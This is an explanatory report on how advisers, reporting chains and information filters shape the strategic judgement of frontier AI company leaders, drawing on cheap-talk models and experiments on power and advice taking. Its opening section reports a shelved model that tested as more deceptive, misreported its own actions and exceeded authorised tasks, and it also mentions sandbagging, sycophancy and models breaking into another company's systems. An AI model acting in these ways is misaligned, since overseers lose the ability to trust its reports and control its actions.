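# How information environments and advisers shape the strategic judgement of technology company leaders

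## Who the leaders are and how information reaches them

A company leader's information environment is all the channels through which they learn about the company and the world, and the filters on each channel. An adviser here is anyone whose view the leader hears before deciding, whether a subordinate, a director, an investor, a friend, a consultant or an AI assistant. Economists, psychologists and management scholars have long studied how advisers affect strategic judgement, which is a leader's assessment of large, uncertain choices that are hard to reverse.

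How information and advisers shape leaders' judgement matters more now because a handful of people head the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They include Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI. All five helped to found the organisation they run, though Hassabis answers to a parent company. Any of them may have a distorted view, meaning one that the available evidence does not support. A leader who sees the evidence clearly but wants something that other people do not want is a different problem.

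### A decision to hold back a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions, and tended to go beyond authorised tasks without checking back (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety. Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

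Rai attributes the decision to the company rather than to a person. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, gives the final choice on deployment to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or designee appoints its members and chair and may decide without it. These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting them by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a board committee.

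If the question reached Altman, he would first have to know what the model does. Testers run the evaluations, staff report the results, and the advisory group turns those reports into a recommendation, so he would be reading a summary of a summary unless he asked for more. He would also have to know how far to trust the tests, because a model may perform differently under evaluation than in real use. OpenAI calls this sandbagging in its framework. A model that misreports its own actions also makes every later report less reliable, even if the people writing it are honest.

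Waiting also meant losing revenue. Astra was to go into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and the cancellation came a day before the company's annual developer conference. Product and finance staff could estimate the loss, but they would have their own stake in the answer.

Leaders also need to know what their rivals are doing, but that information may be missing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained of making consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This can matter in practice because the 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only after OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this happened.

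### The channels and their filters

Chief executives probably learn most of what they know about the company through reports from below. At each level, someone who depends on the reader for pay and promotion typically selects what to pass up, then shortens it and perhaps softens it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet American and European legal requirements, lists several ways a safety incident can come to light: automated monitoring, escalation by employees, complaints from users, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off the platform. Staff then judge how severe the incident is and notify "appropriate internal teams". Many people inside the company can therefore know of an incident before the chief executive does.

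Reorganisations change who writes these reports. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, it matters to a chief executive whether one team is still responsible for compiling bad news about catastrophic risk.

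A board of directors could correct for what subordinates leave out, but directors learn about a company mainly from its managers. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee is to have "visibility into processes" and can require reports from the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee. The committee therefore gets much of its material from the person whose decisions it reviews. The board can reverse a decision, but that power is hard to use when nobody has told the board about the problem.

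Investors see many companies and can make comparisons that insiders cannot. But their financial stake influences what they tell leaders, and an investor who hopes for a place in the next funding round has a reason to be agreeable. Peers (other founders, old friends, rivals) know the job firsthand, so their opinions carry unusual weight. However, leaders choose their friends, who may have had similar careers, and rivals conceal whatever matters most to competition.

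Clients set the questions for consultants, bankers, lawyers and outside scientists, and decide whether to hire them again. Under OpenAI's 2026 framework, the company "may solicit" the views of external experts, including on whether its safeguards are good enough. Having this option is better than not having it, but the company still chooses which experts to consult and when.

The press is the least deferential channel because journalists have no obligation to the leader. But they choose stories for their news value and depend on what sources will tell them. A leader who has received hostile coverage can easily attribute an accurate story to hostility. AI assistants are the newest channel. An assistant has no career to protect, but it may agree with its user more than the facts support, a tendency researchers call AI sycophancy, and it starts from whatever facts and framing the user supplies.

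These filters are what one would expect from each adviser's position, but researchers have studied some much more closely than others. Bromiley and Rau (2016), in *Social, Behavioral, and Cognitive Influences on Upper Echelons During Strategy Process*, collected 149 articles on top managers and strategy from the decade to mid-2014. Their tables list fifteen studies under chief executives' social ties and only one under advice-seeking by top management teams. They also concluded that much work remained on how chief executives and their senior teams think, especially where the two interact. The Astra test results would have passed between a chief executive and a senior team in this kind of interaction.

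### What the leader brings to the information

Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that an organisation reflects its top managers, so that its strategic choices and performance are "partially predicted" by their backgrounds. The theory is based on bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited attention and limited ability to calculate. Nobody can take in everything about a large company and its markets, so each manager attends to part of it and interprets that part through past experience. Two chief executives can therefore read the same memo and come away with different pictures of the company. Bekos and Chari (2026), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, describe how a manager's knowledge and values shape their reading of a situation, which shapes their decision and, in turn, the company's results.

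Researchers can rarely observe how an executive interprets a memo, so many have looked for links between company outcomes and traits they can observe, such as age, tenure and career history. These links can be hard to interpret. If long tenure were linked to few changes of strategy, for example, the executive might have stopped hearing bad news, stopped believing it, or been content with things as they were. Bromiley and Rau describe later work that tests whether observable traits are good proxies for psychological ones, and further work on executives' power and social ties.

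Journalists' portraits of the AI leaders reflect something like upper echelons theory. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*. In its account, Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and later fought to restrain the bomb's use. It describes Altman as having an unshakable belief in scaling, which means making models more capable by enlarging them and training them on more data. It describes Hassabis as having doubted scaling and expected scientists and world leaders to govern the development of AI in a laboratory. These second-hand accounts, written after the outcomes were known, illustrate the theory but do not test it. They also describe the men's motives more than what they read or heard.

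### When the leader's picture matters most

Managerial discretion is the latitude of action open to a decision maker in a given situation. The head of a regulated water company has little of it, because regulators, routines and existing pipes determine most of what the company does, so this person can be badly mistaken about the world and still do limited harm. *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) traces the concept to a 1987 paper by Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein, who placed its sources at three levels.

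A leader's discretion depends on the industry, the organisation and the individual. Leaders have more discretion where products differ greatly between competitors, the market is growing and demand is volatile, and less where the industry is concentrated or heavily regulated, or where suppliers and buyers are powerful. Inside the organisation, spare cash and talent widen a leader's options, while size, age, fixed routines and entrenched insiders narrow them. Discretion also depends on the leader's power base, tolerance for ambiguity and how far they believe they control events. Wangrow and colleagues cite a 1982 study in which chief executives who believed more strongly in their own control innovated more, took greater risks and departed further from what competitors were doing. They also cite work from 1972 which found that the quality of management had less effect in established companies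 than in new or recently merged ones.

Founder-led technology companies meet most of these conditions. Their markets grow fast and their products change from year to year. Many have money to spare and few long-established routines. Founders also often have sources of power that hired executives lack: the loyalty of early staff, a public reputation bound up with the company's, and in some companies dual-class shares, which give them more votes per share than other holders. But frontier AI is a concentrated industry that depends on a few suppliers of chips and computing power, which limits what its leaders can do. The largest companies are also bureaucratic, a constraint that Wangrow and colleagues note at Google, Microsoft and Intel despite those companies' wealth. Hassabis, who works inside Google, presumably has less room to act than Altman or Amodei.

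Discretion is also hard to measure. Wangrow and colleagues found that few studies had tried to validate the concept, and that most had measured it by industry, with much less attention to the executive's own characteristics and the internal organisation. For founders, those two factors probably account for most of the difference in discretion.

### Three explanations of a bad decision

When a leader with this much latitude decides badly, the cause may be wrong information, wrong weighing of good information, or aims that other people do not share. All three can lead to the same act, such as releasing a model that should be held back. Releasing a model makes sense if the benefit, *B*, is greater than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the model causes serious harm and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is 10, *L* is 1,000, and a correct reading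 of the test results gives a *p* of 3 per cent. The expected harm is then 30, three times the benefit, so the leader should hold the model back.

Now suppose the leader releases it anyway. An outsider would see the same decision in each of three cases. The summary from subordinates may have left out the worst results and implied a probability of 0.5 per cent, which makes the expected harm only 5. The summary may have been complete, but the leader trusted the company's luck and settled on 0.5 per cent regardless. Or the leader may have accepted the 3 per cent but counted only 200 of the 1,000 units of harm, because the rest would fall on strangers. The expected harm is then 6, still below the benefit of 10.

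A misinformed leader, a leader who weighs evidence badly and a leader with different aims respond differently to new facts and incentives. The misinformed leader should reverse the decision when given the missing results. The leader who weighs evidence badly already has those results, so the test is that leader's record of earlier forecasts. Errors that are consistently in the same direction, even when the leader personally lost by them, point to poor weighing. Overconfidence, believing one's own judgement or prospects are better than the evidence warrants, is the best-studied pattern of this kind. A leader with different aims may forecast as accurately as any critic. More facts will not change that leader's decision, but a change in who bears the harm might, such as a law that makes the company pay for it.

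In practice the explanations overlap. A leader who wants to release a model can appoint advisers who are unlikely to object, and will then be sincerely misinformed. Internal documents help to separate the explanations because they can show who knew what and when, and whether anyone discouraged people from asking. Public statements help much less, since a leader with unusual aims has good reason to describe them in conventional terms.

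Decisions to hold back need the same scrutiny. OpenAI wrote that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. An act that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of someone's aims than a statement that requires none, but it is still ambiguous. After a summer in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, releasing a model that overstepped its instructions could have been bad for business, so a leader who cared only about revenue might also have shelved Astra.

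### Why the evidence is indirect

Almost all the evidence on how advisers and information shape the decisions of technology company leaders comes from studies of other people, or of these leaders under conditions that no researcher controlled. The ideal study would randomly vary what advisers told several hundred heads of giant technology companies and record what they decided, but nobody can run it. There are too few such leaders for reliable statistics, they have little reason to volunteer, and their lawyers have good reasons to keep internal papers private. A researcher also could not reproduce the stakes.

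Each kind of evidence has a different weakness. A formal model shows what follows if advisers and leaders have certain interests and knowledge, but not how often real ones do. Experiments are the best guide to cause and effect because they assign treatments at random, but the participants are usually students, online volunteers or ordinary managers with little at stake. Surveys and interviews can reach real executives and directors, but they rely on what those people remember and are willing to admit, and a correlation between answers need not be causal. Company records cover thousands of actual decisions, but researchers must infer a leader's state of mind from indirect signs such as share purchases. Boards also do not choose chief executives at random, which makes cause and effect harder to establish from these records. Testimony and reporting cover technology leaders themselves, but the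 cases are few, the witnesses often have a personal dispute or a large financial interest, and the episodes that become public are mostly those that went wrong.

Whether a finding about students or mid-sized companies applies to a billionaire founder depends on what causes it. If subordinates hold back bad news because they depend on their superior's goodwill, the effect should be at least as strong under a founder who can make or end careers and is hard to remove. If people misjudge a problem because they lack experience with it or have nothing at stake, an experienced founder with a personal fortune in the company may do better than students in a laboratory.

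## Formal models of why advisers shade what they tell leaders

Economists' formal models of advice offer several reasons why a leader might learn less than the adviser knows, and some of them apply even to honest advisers.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and that nobody can verify at the time. Much of what a chief executive hears in meetings is cheap talk. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the adviser knows something the leader needs to know but wants a slightly different decision than the leader does.

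Suppose a leader must decide what share of the company's computing power to give a research project. The project head knows the best share for the company, *t*, but the leader thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the leader chooses a share *y*, his or her loss is (*y* − *t*)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The project head agrees that a better project deserves a larger share, but she always wants a little more than *t*. Her loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is her bias, which both of them know.

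If the leader believed every number, the adviser would report *t* + *b* and get exactly the share she wanted. The leader can anticipate this, so precise reports are not credible, even an honest report of *t*. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a presidential adviser who favours military intervention. He tells the president that the conflict is very serious, without saying that he is an interventionist.

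Vaguer reports can still be credible. Suppose the project head says only whether *t* is "low" or "high", with a cut-off at *c*. On hearing "low" the leader chooses the middle of the low range, *c*/2, and on hearing "high" the middle of the high range, (1 + *c*)/2. The project head will report honestly on both sides of the cut-off only if she is indifferent between the two messages when *t* is exactly *c*. Her preferred share at that point, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the leader's two responses, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*. With a bias of 1/20 the cut-off is 0.4. The high range is longer than the low one, so exaggerating when *t* is well below the cut-off would get her more than she wants.

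When her bias is small, she can send more than two messages. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) derives the rule that links neighbouring cut-offs: *t*ₙ₊₁ = 2*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*. Each range is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. *N* ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. With *b* = 1/20, this expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so she can send at most three. The ranges are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 long, so the cut-offs are at about 0.13 and 0.47.

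The leader gives the project a share equal to the middle of the range the project head reports, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A range of length *d* adds *d*³/12 to the leader's average loss, so the three ranges together produce an average loss of about 0.016. Without advice, the leader would choose 1/2 and lose 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. The project head's vague reports therefore remove about four-fifths of the loss, despite the project head's mild bias.

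The same arithmetic gives the results for other biases. The last column shows the leader's loss if the adviser makes the decision herself.

| Adviser's bias, *b* | Most messages possible | Leader's average loss with advice | Leader's loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

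The cut-off between "low" and "high" falls to zero at a bias of 1/4, and at that bias or any larger one the adviser can't convey anything. This limit assumes that the adviser speaks once and the leader then decides. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Straight Talk* that a longer conversation can do better for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35.

The project head's lack of credibility also hurts her. With *b* = 1/20, her average loss is about 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if she could commit to telling the truth. The leader knows the bias and allows for it, so the leader's beliefs are correct on average but imprecise. The model therefore explains why a leader might be poorly informed, but not why a leader would be consistently too optimistic, which would also require the leader to underestimate the adviser's bias.

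The model also does not guarantee that a leader gets even this much information. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that there is always another stable outcome, in which the leader ignores the adviser and the adviser, knowing this, says nothing useful. Economists call this babbling, and it can happen even when the two have identical interests. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides do best with the most informative outcome, but a leader with a reputation for ignoring advice may get the babbling one.

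A leader who controls funding will often face advisers with large biases. A division head whose status depends on her budget may want more money whatever the facts are. Sobel shows that cheap talk then conveys nothing about how much she should get, because she would make the same claim in every case. But she may still be credible when she compares two options. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller who only wants to make a sale can believably tell a buyer which of two products is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A research head who always asks for more computing power might likewise say honestly which of her two projects deserves it more.

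An adviser's comparison of projects becomes less reliable if the leader may well reject them all. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who values the projects as the leader does, but gives no weight to what the leader would gain by rejecting every one. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the leader, the adviser leans towards the project that looks better on paper, even where another would be better for both adviser and leader.

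Leaders can also ask two informed advisers separately. In Wolitzky's account, both will tell the truth if they know that the leader will make a decision they both dislike whenever their answers differ. He notes that this may not be realistic. The leader would have to carry out a decision that may be bad for the company, and advisers who work together could agree on a story beforehand.

Evidence that the leader can check changes the result much more. Suppose advisers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and everyone agrees on which evidence is favourable. The adviser with the best evidence will show it. The adviser with the next best will then show hers too, so that the leader does not assume it is worse, and the same reasoning applies to each adviser with weaker evidence. Sobel explains that in this case all the information comes out. But the leader must know that the adviser has the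 evidence. A chief executive who asks only whether the model is safe is relying on cheap talk, but one who asks for the test records behind a safety summary can check at least some of its claims.

### Yes men

Subordinates can shade their reports even if they want the same decision as the leader. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) traced this to the way firms judge performance. In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) explained that firms rarely pay people in complex jobs by a formula, because employees would neglect whatever the formula left out. Firms commonly rely on a superior's judgement instead. This probably describes most people who report to a chief executive, since nobody can count the output of a head of strategy or safety.

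The leader in the yes-men model wants a subordinate to research a question thoroughly but cannot observe how hard she works. One solution is to reward her for reporting something close to the leader's own rough impression. If the leader knows something about the truth, a subordinate who has done the research will tend to come closer to that impression than one who has guessed, so the reward encourages effort. But it also encourages agreement, because a subordinate who has some idea of what the leader thinks can do better by shifting her report toward it.

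A simpler calculation than Prendergast's illustrates this. Suppose a subordinate's research suggests that a product needs another 12 months, and she has heard that the leader expects 6. She dislikes misreporting, but her pay depends on how close her report is to the leader's view. If *s* is her finding, *m* is what she thinks the leader believes, and *k* is the weight of the reward for agreement relative to her dislike of misreporting, her best report is (*s* + *km*)/(1 + *k*). She reports 12 months if *k* = 0, 9 if *k* = 1, and 7.5 if *k* = 3. A larger reward for agreement therefore makes her report less accurate, even though she dislikes misreporting.

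A leader who knew both *k* and *m* could work backwards from 7.5 to 12. But a leader may not know which of their remarks reached the subordinate or how she interpreted them. If the leader is wrong about *m* by one month, the corrected estimate is wrong by *k* months, so the correction is least reliable when the incentive to agree is strongest.

Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to drop incentive pay altogether, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. He also found that the urge to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised, because leaders gain less from relying on reports that partly repeat what they already think.

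Prendergast's model assumes that the leader already has an opinion, that subordinates have some idea of what it is, and that their rewards depend on how their findings compare with it. All three assumptions seem likely to hold for a famous founder. Founders give interviews and post their opinions online, so a new employee may know what the chief executive thinks of a technology before they meet. A founder who decides on promotions, project funding and invitations to small meetings can also reward agreement in many ways without intending to. Subordinates in the model only have to worry about seeming careless or incompetent if their findings are far from what the leader expects. They need not flatter the leader, a behaviour that surveys of managers have measured directly.

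Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, studied how firms protect themselves against superiors who reward favourites. They found that firms would make pay less sensitive to performance and use bureaucratic procedures to allocate rewards, even though everyone knows the procedures are sometimes inefficient. A fixed pay grade or a promotion committee gives subordinates less reason to please one person. Many young, founder-led companies have few such procedures, and a founder can often override them.

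### Competing for the leader's favour

Employees also spend time and effort trying to influence decisions that affect them, which economists call influence activities. They may lobby for a larger budget, build up credentials, or look for an outside job offer to strengthen their case for promotion. *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) used the term influence costs for what organisations lose through these activities. Leaders need to hear from the employees with the most useful information about a decision, but those employees often have a personal stake in it, and listening to them encourages them to lobby.

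Influence activities use up resources even if the leader sees through all of them. Suppose two executives compete for control of a new division, which is worth 100 to each of them, and each one's chance of winning equals her share of the total lobbying. In the stable outcome, each spends 25 on lobbying, so together they use up half the value of the prize, and each still has an even chance of winning. With ten equal rivals, total spending rises to 90.

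One remedy is to limit the leader's discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the company. If seniority decides who gets the better office, nobody gains by lobbying for it. However, a company that limits its leader's discretion over important decisions cannot respond to new information. The leader could also refuse to see the lobbyists, but they may be the only people who know what has gone wrong.

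In this theory, the amount of lobbying depends on how much the leader can give away and how freely. A chief executive whose board sets budgets by formula should attract little. A founder who can redirect thousands of chips to a favoured team after one conversation should attract a great deal, and much of what they hear will come from people trying to win something. But the theory assumes that employees expect lobbying to work. A founder who consistently ignores it, and is known to, should face less of it despite having the same formal powers.

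### Advisers who disagree

The cheap-talk and yes-men models both suggest that a leader will learn more from advisers who share the leader's goals and have no reason to please anyone. But Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, found that if advisers have to work to find evidence, a leader can be better off choosing one who thinks differently, because an adviser who disagrees with the leader has more reason to look for it.

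In this model, the adviser and leader have the same aims and would agree on the decision if they knew the facts, but they start with different beliefs about the likely facts. The adviser decides how hard to investigate. She can show the leader any evidence she finds or hide it, but she cannot falsify it. Her reward does not depend on her effort or findings, so she gains only if the leader makes what she considers a better decision.

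Suppose a leader and an adviser are considering how many months to delay a launch. The leader's best guess is zero and the adviser's is one, each with a standard deviation of one month. A study's estimate would be equally uncertain, so the leader would move halfway from zero to whatever the study found. The adviser expects the study to find one month and so to move the leader to half a month. If she shows the result whatever it is, and the leader would otherwise not delay, the study reduces her expected squared error, the measure of loss in the cheap-talk model, by 1.25. For an adviser who shares the leader's guess, the reduction is only 0.5. Che and Kartik call this extra incentive the persuasion motive.

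Disagreement also gives her a reason to hide some of what she finds. Suppose the study suggests launching a month early. The adviser, who had thought a month late was best, now thinks the original date is right. If she shows the study, the leader will launch half a month early, so she keeps it to herself. If the leader inferred nothing from her silence, she would hide every result between zero and two months early. She would show a result of more than two months early, because it would change her own mind enough that she would want the leader to act on it.

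A leader who understands this will be suspicious when the adviser reports no evidence, and will lean slightly against the adviser's known opinion. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect. The adviser wants to avoid it, which gives her another reason to look for solid evidence.

Leaders therefore face a trade-off, because an adviser who disagrees with them more will investigate harder but disclose less of what she finds. If effort did not matter, a like-minded adviser would be better. Che and Kartik found that when effort does matter, the leader should choose someone who disagrees at least a little, because very small disagreements cause hardly any hiding but still increase effort by a worthwhile amount.

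The result is weaker for advisers with different aims. An adviser who shares the leader's beliefs but wants something else does not expect the evidence, on average, to move the leader toward the decision she wants, so she has less reason to search for it. A small difference in aims may therefore do the leader more harm than good. A critic on the safety team may have a different view of the risk, or may simply care more about safety than about growth. The model suggests that the first kind of critic is more useful, but in practice a leader may find it hard to tell the two apart.

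In the cheap-talk table, a leader with a mildly biased adviser does better to let the adviser decide, provided the adviser already knows the answer. Che and Kartik reach a different conclusion when the adviser must first work to find the answer. She may work less if the decision is hers, because she no longer has to persuade anyone.

The important assumption for a leader who controls careers is that the adviser has nothing to fear from disagreeing. A chief executive who hires a critic and then promotes those who agree has recreated the conditions of the yes-men model, and the critic will probably learn to conform. For example, under the 2025 rules, OpenAI's chief executive could fill the Safety Advisory Group with people who expect the tests to find problems, but the benefit would depend on whether they believed their positions were secure.

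### Hearing one source several times

A leader can also end up with a distorted view when every adviser is honest and has nothing to gain. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) modelled people with what they call persuasion bias, a failure to allow for repetition in what they hear. If several acquaintances pass on the same report, such people treat it as several independent reports.

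Suppose a leader thinks a rival is 12 months from releasing a new model, and a well-placed source says 4 months. If the two estimates are equally precise, the leader should give each a weight of 1/2 and settle on 8 months. But suppose the leader hears the source's estimate from three friends and does not realise that they all got it from the same place. The leader then treats it as three separate estimates, each as good as the leader's own, so the source gets a weight of 3/4 and the leader settles on 6 months.

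The leader also becomes too confident. If each original estimate has an error variance of 1, the correct average has a variance of 0.5. The double-counted average has a variance of 0.625 because it puts too much weight on one source, but the leader believes the variance is 0.25, as it would be with four independent estimates. With nine friends instead of three, the source's weight rises to 9/10 and the true variance to 0.82, while the leader believes the variance is 0.1. As the number of friends grows, the leader's estimate approaches the source's, and the leader becomes nearly certain of it.

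DeMarzo and colleagues showed that a person's influence in such a network depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. An investor who talks to all of a founder's friends can therefore greatly influence the founder without being especially well informed. The model also implies that opinions on separate issues tend to line up along a single dimension, so a person's view on one issue is a good guide to their views on the others.

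A source with an interest in the outcome could exploit this. *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) models a biased newspaper whose readers discuss its reports on social media without allowing for the overlap in what they have read. A lobbyist or a rival company could do the same by placing a story with one trusted member of a founder's circle.

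Double counting does not depend on a leader's power over careers or funding, but control over access can make it worse. If a leader sees only a small circle of people who also talk to one another, for instance in private group chats, several opinions may come from one source. Adding people to the circle would not help if they read the same things. The model assumes that the leader does not trace reports to their origin. A busy leader may have no time to do so, and the friends may not remember where they heard something. If the leader does ask, and learns that all three friends are repeating the same person, the correct weight goes back to 1/2.

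## Experiments on power, advice and dissent

Most of the formal models assume that a leader makes the best possible use of what advisers reveal. In experiments, people usually give advice too little weight, and several studies have found that feeling powerful leads them to give it even less.

### Measuring how much advice people use

Researchers measure advice taking by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Suppose a chief executive thinks a project needs 40 engineers, an adviser says 60, and the chief executive settles on 45. The estimate rose by 5 and the advice was 20 higher, so the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the adviser, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted the adviser's figure. Researchers use the same measure for advice from AI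 systems.

In a typical experiment, participants estimate something with a known answer, see another person's estimate, and then give a final one. If the two people are equally well informed, the best weight to give the advice is usually about 0.5, because their errors partly cancel out. If their errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, a final estimate that gives the advice a weight of *w* has an error variance of (1 − *w*)² + *w*². This is 1 if the person ignores the advice, 0.625 at a weight of 0.25, and 0.5 at a weight of 0.5.

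A leader can be right to give advice little weight. If the adviser's error variance is four times the leader's, the best weight for the advice is 0.2. The weight of advice measures how much a leader listened, so researchers also need to know the true answer to judge whether the leader should have listened more.

### Power and confidence

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reported four studies. The first was a field survey of 208 people about to start a graduate business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs. They rated their power at work, including their say over pay, hiring and firing, and their confidence in their own judgement. About four coworkers per person rated how much that person took colleagues' opinions into account.

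People who reported more power got slightly lower ratings for taking advice. One standard deviation more power went with 0.12 standard deviations less advice taking, after controlling for gender, time spent working together, and whether coworkers considered the person a good leader. Without these controls, the correlation was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The control for good leadership is debatable, since listening may be why coworkers consider someone a good leader.

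In the second study, 63 undergraduates estimated tuition fees at seven American universities. They then saw the correct answers, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars and presented as coming from another student. Students who generally felt more powerful in their relationships gave this advice less weight (standardised coefficient −0.32).

Neither study could show that power caused people to take less advice, because people who trust their own judgement may also be better at gaining power. See and colleagues therefore assigned power at random in an online experiment with 254 adults. Everyone first estimated the value of the coins in three jars. One group then spent two minutes writing about a time they had power over others, another wrote about a time they lacked it, and a control group listed recent meals. Everyone then saw accurate advice and could revise their estimates.

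The average weight of advice was 0.19 for people who had recalled having power, 0.28 for those who had recalled lacking it, and 0.26 for the control group. Recalling power therefore made people take less account of advice, while recalling powerlessness made no clear difference. The power and powerlessness groups differed by a little under half a standard deviation.

People who had recalled power were also more confident in their first estimates than those who had recalled powerlessness (4.3 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale), but their estimates were no more accurate. In all four studies, more confident people took less advice, and See and colleagues concluded that power reduces advice taking partly by raising confidence. Confidence explained much more of the effect in the second study, where controlling for it cut the coefficient for power from −0.32 to −0.17, than in the coin experiment,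 where the coefficient fell only from −0.16 to −0.14. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so something else could have affected both confidence and advice taking. They tested mood and the tendency to consider other people's perspectives, and neither explained the results.

The fourth study tested whether power made people less accurate. It returned to tuition fees, with 126 undergraduates, and used real estimates from earlier students as advice, so the advice varied in quality. Participants who had recalled having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had recalled being powerless. Their final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.086), so the common summary that power made people less accurate is a little too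 strong.

The difference between the groups is clearer when their estimates are compared with simple averaging. Both groups would have been more accurate if the students had always split the difference with their adviser. Those who had recalled power did worse than this benchmark by $1,542, and the others by $498 (*p* = 0.013). Across the two rounds of estimates, the students who had recalled power also overestimated how many of their seven answers were right by about 2.8, compared with 2.1 for the others. But even the students who had recalled powerlessness gave the advice only half the weight they should have, so much of the underuse of advice had nothing to do with power.

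A difference of 0.06 in the weight of advice is small, but it can change a close decision. In the earlier model release example, which used invented numbers, releasing the model made sense only if the probability of serious harm was below 1 per cent. Suppose the leader's first estimate is 0.5 per cent and the safety team's is 3 per cent. If the leader gives the team's estimate a weight of 0.25, the revised estimate is 1.125 per cent and the leader holds the model back. With a weight of 0.19, the revised estimate is 0.975 per cent and the leader releases the model. A leader who started at 0.2 per cent would release the model at either weight, but would hold it back if they weighted the team's estimate equally with their own.

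### Expert advice, and doubts about the data

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reported, more worryingly, that powerful people ignored even advisers who clearly knew more than they did. The same researchers published a related paper on teams in 2013. Both papers call for caution because the work of one co-author, the former Harvard professor Francesca Gino, has since come under investigation.

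In June 2023, after an 18-month inquiry, Harvard placed Gino on leave and asked for the retraction of four articles she had co-written, citing concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Neither of the papers on power was among the four articles, but this does not show that their data are sound. Six of Gino's other co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a website that asked all 143 of her collaborators where the data for each study came from and whether they were available. It publishes their answers without checking them. Until someone independent repeats the experiments or verifies the data, no conclusion should depend on these two papers alone.

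In the first of the 2012 paper's four experiments, 107 students estimated the weight of people in photographs. Each then wrote about either having power, lacking power or going to the supermarket, and afterwards saw another person's estimates. Those who wrote about having power ignored this advice completely in 66 per cent of their judgements, compared with 34 per cent in the supermarket group and 26 per cent among those who wrote about lacking power.

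The next two experiments varied the quality of the adviser. In one, students estimated the value of jars of coins with help from an adviser who had or had not practised the task with feedback. In the other, the adviser had ranked in the top 5 per cent of an earlier group or in the middle. The table gives the share of judgements in which participants ignored the advice completely.

| Task and what participants wrote about | Weaker adviser ignored | Stronger adviser ignored |
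|---|---|---|
| Coins, having power | 68% | 76% |
| Coins, lacking power | 23% | 9% |
| Body weight, having power | 53% | 56% |
| Body weight, lacking power | 31% | 7% |

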